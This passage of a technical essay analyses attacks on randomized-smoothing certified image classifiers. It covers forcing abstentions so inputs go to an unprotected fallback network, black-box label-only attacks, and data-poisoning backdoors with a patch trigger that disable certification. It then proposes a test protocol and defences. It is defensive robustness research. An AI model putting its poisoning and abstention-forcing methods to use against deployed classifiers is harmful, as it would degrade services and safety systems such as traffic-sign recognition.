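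If the threshold is above one half, the same argument requires the shorter radius given earlier. A cascade also requires the radius that accounts for its higher noise levels, because the simpler certificate is unsound.

### Abstention inside the certified radius

A real system estimates the confidence from a limited number of votes. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the certificate applies to the ideal classifier, which the deployed one matches only as the number of votes goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who moves an input to just inside its certified radius can leave the winning class with barely more than half the probability, so that PREDICT, with limited votes, abstains at a high rate.

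With few votes, an attacker can often make the system abstain on an image that is well inside the certified radius. For example, σ = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9 give a radius of 0.64. At distance 0.5, the confidence may fall to Φ(1.28 − 0.5/0.5), or 0.61. With 100 votes, CERTIFY requires 66 for the winning class, and a class with probability 0.61 gets that many in only about 18% of runs. In that case, the system abstains about four times in five and hands the altered image to an unprotected network.

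The table repeats the calculation for larger votes. The last two columns give distances from the original image.

| Votes | Votes needed | Abstention rate at distance 0.5 | Abstention rate can exceed 50% beyond | Abstention rate stays below 0.1% up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 550 | under 0.01% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | about 5,155 | practically zero | 0.62 | 0.60 |

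These are worst cases. A real network is unlikely to match the worst-case base classifier described earlier, so a real attack would probably achieve less.

The table also assumes that CERTIFY's first round of votes picks the right class. In the worst case at distance 0.5, a first round of 100 copies picks the wrong class about 1% of the time. The system then abstains no matter how many votes follow, so a large second round also needs a larger first round.

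Jeong and Shin suggest that users could reduce computation by voting with only 100 copies and accepting more abstentions. More abstentions mean fewer answers if the system refuses to predict, but if it uses a fallback, they weaken the protection that the certificates appear to promise.

### How the harm compares with refusing

The error rate α (0.001 in these experiments) still applies at each point inside a valid certified radius, so an attacker who stays inside that radius can make the smoothed classifier abstain often but can hardly ever make it return a different label.

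Suppose an attacker submits the altered image from the example 1,000 times to a system that uses 100 votes. A system that refuses would return the original label about 180 times, decline to answer about 820 times and return a wrong label at most about once. With a fallback, the standard classifier would label those roughly 820 submissions. If the altered image also fools that classifier, the attacker would get about 820 wrong labels.

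The attacker has to divide the vote and fool the standard classifier with the same change, but this may lower the abstention rate only a little. Lengths in perpendicular directions combine by Pythagoras's rule, so a change of length 0.5 can consist of 0.48 aimed at dividing the vote and 0.14 aimed at fooling the standard classifier. If 0.14 is enough to fool the standard classifier, the abstention rate falls only from 82% to about 72%.

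Marking fallback answers as "uncertified" limits the damage if users treat those answers with care. The mark does not reveal an attack, because an ordinary difficult photograph gets the same mark. An attacker who can see the mark also learns when an attempt to force an abstention has worked.

### What black-box attacks found

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three black-box methods, which use only the label returned for each query. They used 200 images and up to 2,000 queries per attack. The base classifier was a ResNet-50, trained without noise at σ = 0.05 and 0.15 and retrained on noisy images at σ = 0.25.

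The successful changes were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, so the classifiers withstood these attacks far beyond the guaranteed range. Surprisingly, all three attacks needed larger changes when the classifier used fewer votes. The attacks rely on a binary search for the boundary between two classes. With few votes, the label near the boundary varies from one query to the next, which causes errors in the search.

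The classifiers in this experiment returned the majority class on every query, so a close vote never sent an image to an unprotected network. It would therefore be risky to conclude that a system with a fallback should use fewer votes. Fewer votes could even make an attacker's search easier, because the standard classifier returns the same label each time and would answer most queries in the zone where the smoothed classifier abstains. An attacker who has copies of the networks also doesn't need to rely on returned labels and can use as many noisy copies of an image as time allows.

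Maho and colleagues also propose a useful definition of a successful attack on a randomized system. They call an altered image adversarial at level P if the system mislabels it with probability at least P. At level 0.8, the attack works in at least four of five runs on average.

### Backdoors that force abstentions

An attacker who can influence training can make certification fail without starting near a certified radius. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies attacks that do this whenever a chosen mark, called a trigger, appears in the image. On images without the trigger, the network keeps its usual accuracy and certificates, so a normal evaluation doesn't reveal the attack.

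Their concern is what happens to the fallback. They divide fallbacks into those that give worse answers, such as a simpler model, and those that cost time or service, such as a human reviewer. If a is the abstention rate, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

A service that receives 10,000 images a day and abstains on 5% needs 500 human reviews a day. If an attack raises abstention to 80%, the service needs 8,000, which may overwhelm the reviewers. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware, where a trigger hidden in a widely used software library could send so many apps to manual review that updates stop. In a self-driving car, a sticker on a traffic sign could force the driver to take over.

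A standard network used as the fallback can classify every image without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. Forcing the certified classifier to abstain therefore does little harm by itself, but each affected image loses its certified prediction and is open to a second attack, this time on the standard network.

The experiments used two ways of planting the trigger, a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in one corner:

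- In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and adds a loss that makes certification fail on images with the patch. This could happen when a company buys a trained model.
- In the indirect attack, the attacker only adds images to someone else's training set. These images carry the patch and random labels, so the network learns no stable answer for them. Their number equals 1% of the clean training images.

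On MNIST, with ordinary training and changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the indirect attack reduced the certified share of images with the trigger patch from 88.3% to 15.6%. On images without the patch, the share fell only from 87.5% to 86.6%, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. On German traffic signs, with a network trained for provable robustness and a change of 0.005 per pixel, the certified share of images with the patch fell from 83.0% to 40.8%.

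One version of the direct attack also trained the network to label triggered images correctly. The network got 98.6% of them right, but certification at 0.05 per pixel fell by 95 percentage points to zero. Someone who checked only accuracy on triggered images would miss the backdoor. The paper's abstract attributes this drop in certification to adding 1% of poisoned data, but the results show it only for the direct attack. The largest drop from poisoning was about 85 points.

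Training for provable robustness prevented most abstentions at the largest changes, but not the errors. At 0.05 per pixel, the certifier certified 93.6% of triggered images after the indirect attack. However, these networks labeled only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average, so nearly all of the certified labels were wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues then tried three existing defences against backdoors. Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images raised the certification rate on triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% on clean images. The other two defences look for signs of a hidden trigger, and neither detected the attack. Both were designed for backdoors that push a network towards a particular wrong class, whereas this one makes its predictions uncertain across all classes.

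All these certifiers are deterministic, like the one in ACE. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors are likely to work against randomized smoothing, but they do not test this. If they are right, denoised smoothing has a further weakness, because the same standard network labels the noisy copies and provides the fallback. A backdoor that makes this network label triggered images at random could both split the vote and make the fallback prediction unreliable.

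### How to test the whole system

An attack on the combined system has to look for changes that make its final output wrong, so testing the two networks separately is not enough. Fooling the standard classifier does no harm if the smoothed classifier still answers correctly, and a change that divides the smoothed classifier's vote, making it abstain, is harmful only if the standard classifier is wrong on the changed input.

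None of the attacks described above targets a smoothed classifier with a standard fallback. Maho and colleagues attack smoothing without a fallback, Lorenz and colleagues attack a different type of certifier, and Jeong and Shin report no attack on their combined system. It is therefore an open question how much accuracy such a system keeps under attack.

A suitable test could work as follows:

1. Fix the largest change the attacker may make, and set the noise levels, threshold and number of votes exactly as in deployment. Certifying with 10,000 votes and then deploying with 100 would hide most of the abstentions in the example above.
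2. Run the unaltered images and sort them into three groups: certified with a radius at least as large as the attack, certified with a smaller radius, and answered by the fallback.
3. Attack each image in two ways. One attack tries to give a wrong class a clear majority. The other tries to divide the vote and fool the standard classifier at once, by lowering the average probability of the leading class over many noisy copies while raising the standard classifier's loss. For images already in the fallback group, the second attack only has to keep the vote divided.
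4. Submit each altered image many times with fresh noise and record how often the system's label is wrong. Keep the more successful attack for each image.
5. Report accuracy under attack for each group, and note which network gave the wrong labels.

The group with large radii also serves as a check on the software. The smoothed classifier should give wrong labels there no more often than about the allowed error rate, so frequent wrong labels suggest a bug or an invalid certificate. The standard classifier's wrong labels in that group measure the harm from forced abstentions.

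A weak attack can look harmless in a single run but succeed when repeated. If an altered image fools the system in 10% of runs, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

As with any empirical defence, a stronger attack may do better against the groups without a sufficient radius.

### Defences and what they cost

**More votes** shrink the zone in which an attacker can force abstentions. In the example, going from 100 votes to 10,000 narrows the zone where abstention can exceed 50% from 0.20 to 0.02, a tenth of the width for a hundred times the computation. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 votes take minutes per ImageNet image.

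The system could use less computation by starting with 100 votes and drawing 10,000 only if the first test fails, giving each test half the permitted error rate. Most ordinary images would then be quick to process. However, an attacker could submit images that always need the 10,000 votes, causing the kind of overload that Lorenz and colleagues describe.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a shorter radius, within which the winning class keeps a margin over its rivals, not just the lead. The last column of the vote table gives this radius for a confidence known to be exactly 0.9. Within it, the smoothed classifier answers at least 99.9% of the time if the first round picks the right class. This takes no extra computation, but it shrinks the radius from 0.64 to 0.24 with 100 votes, and by only 0.04 with 10,000 votes.

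An adversarially trained network would be harder to fool than a standard one as the fallback. It usually makes more errors on ordinary images, and how much accuracy the system loses depends on how often the fallback runs. If the fallback answers 20% of images and the robust network is 10 percentage points less accurate on them, the system's overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. The designer also has to train and store another network, and its answers still have no certificate.

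In high-risk uses, a system can refuse to answer when it abstains. A system that unlocks doors can keep them shut, for example, while a photo library can accept an uncertified label. Refusing restores the protection against wrong labels between the two distances in the first example, but some legitimate users get no answer, and an attacker can shut down the service or flood its human reviewers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise building a fallback that can handle the full load, not just the few difficult cases seen in ordinary testing.

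Monitoring the abstention rate requires little computation and may reveal a large attack, but it is much less effective against a small one. If a system normally abstains on 5% of images, it will abstain on about 50 in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average would go off at 71 abstentions. An attacker who forces ten extra abstentions per 1,000 images would rarely trigger it, and one successful image may be all the attacker needs. A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but produces more false alarms, including from harmless changes such as bad weather, and someone has to investigate each one.
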